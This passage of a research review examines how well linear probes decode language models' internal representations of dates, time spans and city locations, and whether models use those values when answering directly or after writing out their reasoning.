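The probe is a more basic problem, because an ordinary regression with thousands of weights and only 35 years to fit could match any labels perfectly. The paper describes neither a penalty on large weights nor a test on unseen items. Something must have limited the fit, or every model would have scored 1, but it is unclear whether these values measure decodability in the usual sense. It is also unclear how the regression could include 19 models. The abstract gives a total of 20, but two of them are GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose hidden states OpenAI does not publish, so only 18 could be probed.

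Some of the accuracy scores are hard to believe. Qwen3 14B averaged 16.8%, while the much smaller Qwen3 4B averaged 41.5%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B scored 20.0%, against 59.2% for Gemma 3 4B. Qwen3 and gpt-oss models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, so requiring a direct answer may have lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to their grasp of dates. GPT-4o did worse in English (54.3%) than in Arabic (71.3%), and two generations of the OLMo model have identical scores in all five languages. Errors in these scores could inflate or hide a real correlation.

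On balance, the results make it likely that there is a moderate link in English and Chinese. Such a link is more consistent with models having coarse values than with a map that exists only in the probe. But the questions state their dates, so the study is about how models represent dates they have just read, rather than death years or release dates they have to recall.

### Short and long time spans

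A probe can also score so high in every model that its scores can't be used to compare them. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) studied how seven open models represent the time span of a plan. In half of their material, a phrase states the span, as in "The household should allocate funds to emergency savings this afternoon" or the same sentence with "in five years". In the other half, the reader has to infer the span from the activity, such as covering seasonal utility costs (short) or developing an estate plan (long).

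They fitted linear probes at every layer to tell short from long. They also asked the models to label each sentence "short" or "long", after showing them two worked examples. The table gives the probe accuracy at the best layer and each model's own accuracy, in percent.

| Model | Stated span, probe | Stated span, model | Inferred span, probe | Inferred span, model | Fit to a logarithmic scale (R²) |
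|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2 | 94.8 | 99.5 | 87.2 | 0.953 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.0 | 94.3 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 0.936 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.0 | 92.4 | 99.3 | 89.4 | 0.944 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.9 | 92.0 | 99.4 | 88.9 | 0.954 |
| Gemma2-2B | 98.9 | 87.2 | 99.1 | 70.4 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98.8 | 85.8 | 99.0 | 75.2 | 0.923 |
| Pythia-12B | 99.0 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 69.7 | 0.905 |

When the sentence stated the span, the probes did equally well on Pythia-12B and Qwen3-8B, but Pythia's own answers were 32 points worse than Qwen's. Stated spans were very easy for the probes because the sentences use a list of just 13 phrases, and in Gemma2-2B the best probe was at the first layer. Inferred spans require knowledge of the activity, and the best layer for them was always between 31% and 58% of the way up the model, but the probes still scored about 99% on every model.

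Part of the difference between probe and model is that the probes learned the boundary between "short" and "long" from thousands of labelled sentences, while the models had two examples.

The last column uses a finer measure. Gupta and Shenk took sentences about an awaited event and varied only its date, in ten steps from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years". They projected the average hidden state for each step onto the probe's direction and checked how closely the ten positions followed the logarithm of the number of days. Across the seven models, this fit correlates at 0.84 with accuracy on stated spans and at 0.90 with accuracy on inferred ones. So a link with accuracy appears with this graded measure but not with the short-or-long probe. But seven models are very few, and the three with the poorest fit are the two smallest and Pythia, an older model with much less training text, so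 general ability could explain the whole pattern.

Gupta and Shenk also studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention. They ranked the heads by how well a probe could read the time span from their output, and again by how much the model's answer changed when they replaced that output. For stated spans, the two top-ten lists had no heads in common in six of the seven models, and one in the seventh. This doesn't show that the encoded time span goes unused, because a probe could read it from the typical head with 93 to 98% accuracy, and the top ten were only slightly ahead of the rest. When nearly every part of a network contains some information, where a probe reads it best is a poor guide to where the network uses it.

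### When the map forms in training

Comparisons between finished models always mix decodability with size, data and design. Following one model through its training avoids this. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small six-layer transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Each city has a random number for a name, so the spelling of names cannot help the probe. The models never received any coordinates. They learned only from the answers to geometric questions such as

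dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769

where the distance is measured on a flat map in tenths of a degree. Six other tasks involve the area of a triangle, the angle between three cities, the compass direction from one city to another, whether a city lies inside the outline formed by others, the perimeter of a polygon, and whether two line segments cross.

When a model was trained on just one of the seven tasks, a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates with an R² near 1 for six of them. When Park trained a model on angles alone, R² began to rise shortly before accuracy did. The arrangement of the cities in the hidden states hardly changed after the first 15% of training, but the model's answers kept improving.

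The later improvement therefore probably came from better use of the positions. At that earlier stage, the model had well-arranged positions but gave mediocre answers. This supports the idea that the calculation fails, at least for part of a model's development. However, Park judged the arrangement from plots at six points in training, which would not reveal small gains in precision that might matter for close pairs.

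Crossing was the exception. A model trained only on questions about crossing segments stayed near chance, and R² never rose. When Park trained a model on crossing and any one of the other tasks, it learned both. Park suggests that the easier task supplies the coordinates that crossing needs. If so, having the positions helps a model learn to reason about them, but the second task could have helped in another way, such as by getting the network past an early plateau.

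Models with similar R² values can arrange the cities very differently. Training on distance produced long threads of cities, training on angles produced a sheet, and training on compass directions produced scattered clusters. Park compared the models using centred kernel alignment, which measures, from 0 to 1, how closely two networks match in which items they represent as similar. Some pairs of models trained on different single tasks scored as low as 0.48, while pairs of models trained on two tasks each always scored above 0.84, even if they had no task in common. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the map appeared in the strongest components of the hidden states without a probe, so the probe can't have created it.

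### Places added after training

Park then took the model that had learned all seven tasks and trained it further on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called Atlantis. This training consisted mainly of 100,000 questions from a single task, each involving at least one Atlantis city. A model that relies on one shared map should be able to locate the new cities from these questions and then use their locations in the other six tasks.

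To compare tasks with different units, Park used a score that is 0 if the model handles the new cities no better than before and 1 if it handles them as well as ordinary cities. For tasks with numerical answers it is

score = log(E₀ / E) / log(E₀ / E_c)

where E₀ is the error on new cities before the additional training, E the error afterwards, and E_c the error on ordinary cities. If E₀ is 1,000 and E_c is 10, for example, reducing the error to 100 earns a score of 0.5.

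Learning the new cities through angles improved the model's answers on all the tasks, while learning them through distances improved only its answers about distance. The distances contained enough information to locate the cities, since on a flat map a city's distances from three known cities that are not in a line determine its position exactly.

Next, Park trained the model on pairs of tasks. Training on a pair that included distance tended to give worse results than training on the better of the two tasks alone, so distance interfered with what the model learned from the other task.

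The positions of the new cities followed the same pattern. Park fitted a linear probe to 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to the cities of Atlantis, much like a held-out block test. When the model had been trained on angles and compass directions, the probe put the new cities near their true positions. When it had been trained on distances and perimeters, the probe failed completely. Across all pairs of tasks, the errors were nearly ten times as large when one of the tasks was distance. When Atlantis was part of the original training, the probe located its cities as well as any others, so positions in mid-ocean were not inherently difficult. A model with about four times as many parameters still did worse when its training included distance.

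This is the clearest case in which decodability and reasoning increase and decrease together. Both seem to depend on whether a new city's position has the same form as the old cities' positions, because a probe fitted to the old cities and the model's other skills rely on that form. The distance-trained model also shows the reverse of the gap, since it could answer questions about the distance to cities that a probe for the shared map would misplace. Poor decoding therefore does not prove that a model lacks the information.

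Park describes the findings as correlational and doesn't explain why distance behaves so differently. The result also may not apply to large models. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, further trained GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance and compass direction of five hidden cities from known cities at least 2,000 km away. The hidden cities had names such as "City 50337". The model then named the right city 56% of the time without writing out its reasoning. When asked which food people commonly eat there, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, it gave the right food an average probability of 57%.

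Unlike Park's model, GPT-3.5 could therefore apply what it had learned to entirely different questions. It had two advantages. The training data included directions, and the hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, so GPT-3.5 only had to connect a new name to a city it already had a great deal of information about, rather than learn a new place. Making that connection didn't require much precision, and the model's distances to far-off cities were wrong by 283 km on average. OpenAI does not release the model's hidden states, so nobody can check whether "City 50337" took on the decoded coordinates of Paris.

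Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, removed the second advantage. They invented 1,024 places in a 100 km by 100 km square and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on sentences that give the distance and direction from one place to another. They then asked the model about pairs that had not appeared in training. They also trained nonlinear probes, which can do some of the calculation themselves, to read positions and distances from the model's hidden states.

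| Pairs used in training | Error in the model's stated distance | The same in km, roughly | Error in distance read from hidden states | Error in position read from hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.63% | 1.4 | 1.28 km | 2.13 km |
| 60% | 0.85% | 0.4 | 1.04 km | 1.26 km |
| 80% | 0.11% | 0.06 | 0.85 km | 1.18 km |

(The conversion to kilometres uses 52 km, the average distance between two random points in such a square.)

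With more training data, the model's error fell by a factor of 24, while the error of the decoded distances fell by only a third. With 80% of the pairs in training, the model's answers were far more precise than anything the probes recovered, so computing the answers from decoded positions would have made them worse. Some of this difference arises because the probes were tested on places absent from their training data, while the model was tested only on new combinations of places from its training data. Still, a modest improvement in decoding can accompany a very large improvement in answers, as in Park's models late in training.

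Xia and colleagues also trained the model to describe the shortest route between two places along a grid of roads, leaving 200 places out of the training routes. For those places, a model that had first learned distances and directions described routes that started an average of 5.3 km from the right spot, compared with 49.3 km for a model that had learned only routes. Knowledge of position therefore carried over to a new kind of question, but it was too rough to be of much use, since neither model found the shortest route between any two of these places.

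When the training did include routes between these 200 places and the others, the model found the exact shortest route for 83.6% of new pairs, and a probe tracked its position along the route with an R² of 0.99. But when the researchers changed one step of a route, putting the model on a different road, it chose a usable next road only 11.85% of the time.

They conclude that the model lacks a coherent representation of the road network, but the probe's errors suggest another possibility. The probe missed the true position by 3 km on average, and the roads are 1 km apart. If the model's own estimate of position was equally rough, it could not have distinguished neighbouring roads. An R² of 0.99 may be more than enough for judging distances across the city but too low for choosing the next turning.

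### From one question to the next

A model's average scores do not show whether it lacked the information for the questions it got wrong. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of failure in models that answer questions about images. In a perceptual failure, a linear probe cannot find the necessary information in the activations that produce the answer. In a cognitive failure, the probe finds the information but the model still answers wrongly.

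They used a driving simulator to make images that differ in one respect only, such as whether a pedestrian is present or which of a truck's indicator lights is on. The object was between 5 and 50 metres away. They then fitted probes at every layer of small models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Because some questions have two possible answers and others five, they corrected accuracy for guessing:

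corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Probes could almost perfectly decode whether a pedestrian was present at distances up to 20 metres, but did less well beyond that. For the truck's lights, the corrected accuracy of a probe that read the average over the whole image was about 10% until the middle layers of the language model, where it jumped to about 90% at short distances. The information was present earlier, but it was spread over different parts of the image until the language model combined it. By contrast, in some models a probe could partly recover a pedestrian's walking direction from the image-processing layers at 5 metres, but much less well from the layers that produce the answer.

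Questions about dates and places could fail in the same way. A year may be decodable at a person's name but never reach the final token, where the answer begins. A probe at the name would suggest that the model encodes the year but doesn't use it, while a probe at the final token would suggest that the model doesn't encode the year at all. Studies that compare decoding with answers should therefore probe both positions.

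These driving results group the images by concept and distance, while text allows a closer look at single questions. *Hopping Too Late* found that the right answer was often decodable even when the model got a chained question wrong, though less often than when it got the question right. A model is therefore more likely to answer correctly when the right answer is decodable, but it can still fail.

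For comparisons between two people or places, one could check whether the model and the probe make mistakes on the same pairs. Suppose each gets 75% of the pairs right. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 6%. If the model compares the same values that the probe reads, the overlap could be as high as 25%. However, some overlap would occur anyway, because close pairs and obscure names are difficult for both.

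A fair test would therefore compare pairs with the same true separation and similarly famous names, and check whether the model's answers match the decoded values even when those values are wrong. For example, if the probe wrongly puts Dante's death after Marco Polo's, the test would check whether the model also answers that Marco Polo died first. If the model and the probe make the same error on many such pairs, they probably rely on the same imprecise values. If the model is wrong just as often when the decoded order is right, its errors must come from somewhere else.

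## Does the gap close when the model writes out its steps?

If a model encodes accurate longitudes for Reno and San Diego and errs only in comparing them, it should do better when it writes both longitudes down first. If the longitudes are rough, writing them down should help little, unless the model can write a more precise longitude than the one it uses when answering directly.

### Comparing invented people

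The most controlled evidence comes from *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), for which Allen-Zhu and Li wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Because the people were invented, no other text could contain the answer to a question comparing two of them. The researchers trained a 12-layer network on five differently worded versions of each biography, and it learned to state nearly everyone's birth date and 98% of the majors.

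The researchers then trained the model on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. Some questions compared two birth months. Others asked whose major was "luckier", according to arbitrary scores from 0 to 99 that the researchers had assigned to 100 majors. Half of the training answers began with the relevant facts, as in "October; September. No." In the test, the researchers could make the model state these facts first or answer directly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

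| Question | Guessing | Direct answer | Facts stated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Was A born in a later month than B? | 54.2 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Difference between the two birth months | 8.3 | 63.0 | 95.4 |
| Is A's major luckier than B's? | 50.5 | 55.0 | 99.6 |
| Difference between the two majors' scores | 1.0 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

Training on worked answers did not improve the model's direct answers. A model trained without worked answers scored about the same on picking the luckier major (53.9%) and slightly higher on finding the difference between months (67.2%).

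The model failed on majors even though it could find their scores. When the researchers trained it to give the score of one person's major, it did so directly for 91.7% of people. By the coin-toss calculation for dated events, it should then order 92% of pairs correctly, so it had the same trouble as the models that could date two events but not order them.

The results for majors probably understate how well models can compare years and latitudes, though. A real model's training data includes a huge number of texts that give years in order, while the luckiness scores follow no pattern and have to be learned from the questions alone. More training also helped. With a larger network, 5 million people and questions about half of them, direct comparisons of majors reached 69.7%. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the results as barely better than guessing. That is true of the score differences (1.2%)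 but not the comparisons.

Most errors that remained after the model stated the facts were errors of recall. Suppose it states a person's fact correctly with probability h, and guesses with success rate b whenever either fact is wrong. Its score should then be

h² + (1 − h²) · b

After training on questions about only 10,000 people, the model stated birth months correctly 78.1% of the time. The formula predicts 64.2% accuracy on differences between months, and the model scored 61.5%.

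Writing out steps sometimes helped even when the question required no comparison. Some models could give a full birth date such as "October 2, 1996" but did badly when asked for the year alone. In the biographies, the year always came after the month and day, and the models apparently had to write those before they could give the year.

Allen-Zhu and Li also asked GPT-4 which of two people from Wikipedia was born earlier, allowing only a yes or no answer. It could give these people's birth dates correctly 99% of the time. It ordered 71.1% of pairs correctly when both people were born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% when both were born between 1900 and 1910, where guessing would score 54.5%. The researchers suspect that the training data contained fewer examples from the shorter period. A simpler explanation is that the people were closer in age. Two people drawn at random from the longer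 period are about 17 years apart on average, compared with three or four years for the shorter one. Under the formula given earlier for decoded values, a typical error of 19 years in each date would produce scores of about 71% and 55%.

When GPT-4 answers directly, it seems to compare approximate dates, even though it can write the exact ones. In Allen-Zhu and Li's printed examples, it answered correctly when it stated the dates first, but they report no score for this.

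### Combining two facts in one pass

Later experiments suggest that how a model learned a fact affects whether it can use the fact without writing it down. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They held out the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") for 243 of the pairs. The models recalled the single facts and combined them well when they wrote out the steps, but their direct answers were no better than chance.

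Facts stored in the wrong layers, as in Wang and colleagues' small networks, cannot be the whole explanation. By chance, about half the pairs should be stored in a workable order, so if this were the only problem, the model would score around 50%. The researchers also forced the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, but this did not help.

The models combined facts directly when both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also combined an invented fact with a real one from their original training. Rome's latitude is a real fact from that training, so the complete failure on pairs of invented facts probably does not extend to it.

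With real facts, strong models can usually add two recalled numbers directly, but Greenblatt found that they did much worse when they also had to name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the sum. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 7.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 89.0% to 36.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. A question about direction also ends with turning a number into a word, although choosing among four compass points is much easier than choosing among more than a hundred elements.

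Greenblatt also put all the facts for each step into the prompt as tables. Opus 4.5 then followed chains of two and three steps perfectly, as long as the prompt repeated the question and the tables. For a strong model, having the facts in the prompt removes most of the difficulty. Smaller models can still fail. Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter transformers mostly failed even when the prompt stated the birth years, and changing the wording, the answer format or the type of fact did not help. A smaller model that fails this way would have to write down the intermediate step as well as the facts.

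Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (*All for One*, 2025) traced where a direct calculation takes place in Llama-3-8B, using arithmetic problems with three numbers. For the first 15 of the model's 32 layers, they kept each token from receiving information about the other numbers by replacing its hidden state with an average over many prompts that had the same token in that position. They then let the last token receive information from the other tokens for just two layers, and the remaining layers completed the calculation with no further input from them. The model still correctly answered 99.5% of the additions it had originally got right. When they blocked the last token from receiving this information in only the first of those two layers, accuracy dropped sharply on every kind of problem.

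The model could therefore do the whole calculation at the last token, in the upper half of the network, without adding the first two numbers at an earlier token and bringing the result forward. If questions about cities work the same way, both longitudes have to be ready about halfway up, which fits the finding that edits at a name stop having an effect there. About 15 layers would then remain for comparing the longitudes and choosing a word.

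This is an extrapolation, because the numbers in these sums were given in the text and each was a single token. The restricted model also solved almost none of a set of simple word problems about cookies, while the full model solved more than 99% of them. Questions about named places may well need more information to pass between tokens than plain sums do.

### Reno and San Diego, with and without steps

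To answer directly whether Reno is east or west of San Diego, the model has to retrieve a longitude at each city's name, bring both to the last token, find which is larger, apply the rule that a larger western longitude is further west, and produce "west". It could instead compare the positions of Nevada and California, which gives the wrong answer.

A model writing out its steps would state that Reno is at about 119.8° W and San Diego is at about 117.2° W, then conclude that Reno is further west because 119.8 is greater than 117.2. It would be comparing two written numbers, without using the positions of Nevada and California.

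The chain can also give the right order when the written longitudes are slightly wrong. The true difference is 2.65°, so the order would be wrong only if the errors moved the two longitudes towards each other by more than that in total. By the earlier estimate, the decoded longitudes would give the right order 64% of the time. Written longitudes with a typical error of 1° would give it 97% of the time.

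Written steps could help by making the comparison easier or by making the values more precise. To test which, one could put the decoded longitudes, errors included, in the prompt and ask the model to compare them. If it chose correctly about 64% of the time but did worse when answering directly, the problem would be in the comparison. If its direct answers were also about 64% correct, imprecise values would be enough to explain the errors.

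### Ordering events whose dates the model knows

In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman separate ordering from recall. Their work was motivated by finance, where researchers test a model's forecasts by telling it to use only information from before a certain date. That instruction is useless if the model cannot tell the order of events.

They first asked GPT-4.1 for the year of each event and kept only the events it dated correctly. This left 100 events, one for each year of the twentieth century. They then drew random lists of these events, shuffled them and asked the model to return the events in order without commentary. The table shows the average over 20 lists of each length. The third column follows from Kendall's τ.

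| Events in the list | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order | Lists entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 94% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 94% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.87 | 94% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.81 | 91% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.66 | 83% | 0% |

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman stress how quickly the last column falls. Up to 20 events, this mostly reflects how strict the measure is. A model that ordered each pair of neighbouring events correctly 80% of the time, independently, would get 41% of five-event lists entirely right (0.8⁴), 13% of ten-event lists (0.8⁹) and 1% of twenty-event lists. The drop in correct pairs at 50 and 100 events is better evidence of a real difficulty with long lists. All the lists come from the same hundred events, so the average pair is equally far apart in a long list and a short one.

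Spacing the events more widely helped little. In a second test, with events from AD 43 to 2025 and most pairs at least 50 years apart, the model got everything right in 55% of five-event lists, 20% of ten-event lists and none of the longer ones. If imprecise dates were the main problem, gaps of a century should have removed most of the errors. This evidence is limited because each figure comes from 20 lists and eight of the 30 events in the pool fall after 1999.

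The researchers tested written reasoning only on US presidents. They excluded Cleveland and Trump, whose terms were not consecutive, and again kept only presidents whose starting year the model could state. GPT-4.1 put 87% of five-name lists in perfect order, 36% of ten-name lists and none with 30 or more names. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell similarly when it answered directly. With its reasoning mode on, it ordered every list correctly, including those with all 43 names.

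GPT-5 has a setting for how much it reasons before it answers. At medium and high effort it made no mistakes at any list length. At low effort it made mistakes only on lists of 25 names, and still got 95% of those lists right. At minimal effort its exact matches fell sharply as the lists grew, much like GPT-4.1's, while the rank correlation stayed at 0.94 or higher. The paper's abstract groups low effort with minimal effort, but in the detailed results low effort is close to perfect.

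GPT-5 does not show its reasoning, but Claude does. In the printed example, which has 30 names, Claude listed the presidents with their terms of office, marked those who were not in the question, and then copied out the rest in order. This is very close to what Allen-Zhu and Li trained their small network to do.

A harder task required the models to select presidents from the full list before ordering them. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model selected exactly the right names.

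| Model | First name begins with A, B or C | Born in Ohio or Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, direct | 81 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 99 | 98 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 100 | 100 |

The researchers checked only whether GPT-4.1 could recall the starting years, so it may have been unable to recall some of the birthplaces. Missing birthplaces cannot explain Claude's results. The same model went from 2 to 98 when it could reason first, so it must already have stored them.

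Combining more dates also made direct answers worse. Several presidents were alive at the same time if

latest birth year ≤ earliest death year

When half the groups in a prompt overlapped, GPT-4.1 correctly judged whether the presidents overlapped for 95.0% of groups of two, 91.0% of groups of three and 85.4% of groups of four. When all six groups in a prompt were overlapping sets of four, it recognised only 62.4% of them. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman did not run this test on models that reason before answering.

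### Places described by an offset

For geography, the closest comparison gives a much weaker result. *ReaGeo* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to locate places in Beijing from search queries, addresses and descriptions such as "200 meters south of the intersection". The model answers with a geohash, a short code in which each added character narrows the location to a smaller rectangle. In the first stage of training, it learned to describe a place in relation to its neighbours before giving the code. In the second, it practised on descriptions with random offsets of 30 to 500 metres, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for codes close to the true position.

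The researchers then removed parts of the training in turn:

| Version | Average error | Within 100 m | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 481.2 m | 51.3% | 20 |
| Without written reasoning | 475.5 m | 48.7% | 80 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 599.2 m | 40.6% | 26 |

Without written reasoning, slightly fewer answers fell within 100 metres, but the average error was also slightly smaller. These figures combine offset descriptions with ordinary queries, so the effect on offsets alone cannot be separated out. The written steps also contained no calculation. They gave the model practice in relating a place to nearby streets, and users can switch them off after training. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether written steps repair a failed calculation.

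A system that located every landmark perfectly but ignored the offset, meaning the stated distance and direction from the landmark, would be within 100 metres of the target about 15% of the time, because only that share of the offsets is shorter than 100 metres. ReaGeo was within 100 metres 32.6% of the time, so it does use the offset, unlike GPT-4o in the test on New Zealand museum records. Its figure was still 22.4% for directions such as north-east, which never occurred in its training. But it was within 100 metres for 70% of ordinary queries, so applying the offset still introduced many errors.

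### Whether the written value is the decoded one

When a model writes that Reno is at 119.8° W, it may be repeating a line from an encyclopedia, which could be stored separately from whatever a linear probe reads at the word "Reno". If so, the written steps succeed without using the decoded longitude, and their success is no evidence that the decoded longitude was accurate.

Models often state dates more precisely than probes decode them, which is consistent with the objection. The results on presidents also suggest recitation. GPT-4.1's rank correlation fell as the lists grew, then rose to 1.000 when the question included all 43 names. It also often added presidents who were not in the question, including in 85% of trials with 40 names. It had evidently memorized the whole sequence, and Claude may have used the same sequence when it wrote out the terms of office. Reasoning models' perfect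 scores on presidents are therefore weaker evidence that they compare dates than perfect scores on unrelated events would be.

A model can also give a correct direct answer by drawing on memorized text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because her name and that country often appear in the same texts. They therefore excluded questions for which the name and the answer might have appeared together in training. Few of the comparisons between direct and step-by-step answers take this precaution. Where such associations help direct answers, the scores understate the benefit of writing out the steps.

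Heinzerling and Inui's edits to Llama 2's activations changed the birth years it stated, so the written year depends at least partly on something a linear readout can detect. This is evidence against a complete separation between decodable and written values. A partial separation remains possible, just as the current year a model states can differ from the one its tenses imply.

A decisive experiment would change the decoded longitude of Reno before the model starts writing. If the written longitude shifted by the same amount and the final answer changed to match, the written steps would be using the decoded value. If the model still wrote 119.8° W, it would be getting the number from a source other than the decoded value.

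The success of written reasoning is also consistent with the geometry coming from the probe rather than the model. A model with no internal map, only a memorized longitude for each city, would also answer correctly once it wrote down the two cities' longitudes.

### Errors that remain

The clearest recent comparison of direct and written answers is Han and Liu's test on the Chinese cycle of sixty day names, in which written reasoning raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from chance level to 86%. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, because a model that had memorized the name of each date would have scored above chance when answering directly. The counting itself must have improved. This strongly supports the view that direct calculation fails, but the questions stated the dates, so the test involved almost none of the recall that a question about two lives or two cities requires.

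When a task requires recall, failed recall accounts for many of the remaining errors, as it did for Claude Haiku 5.5 on the same test. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman removed every president whose starting year a model could not state, so the perfect scores of GPT-5 and Claude apply only to facts the models could recall. Longer reasoning does not enable a model to state the longitude of a village that hardly appears in its training data.

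Models can also get long calculations wrong when they write out the steps, as they did with polygon areas in GPSBench. They can even make mistakes in simple ordering. With reasoning switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the order exactly right 82% of the time when it was given the 15 presidents born in Ohio or Virginia and only had to sort them. When it had to pick out the same presidents itself first, it succeeded 97% of the time. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman suggest that selecting the names made the model check them more carefully. If so, some of the remaining errors come from reasoning too little about a question that looks easy.
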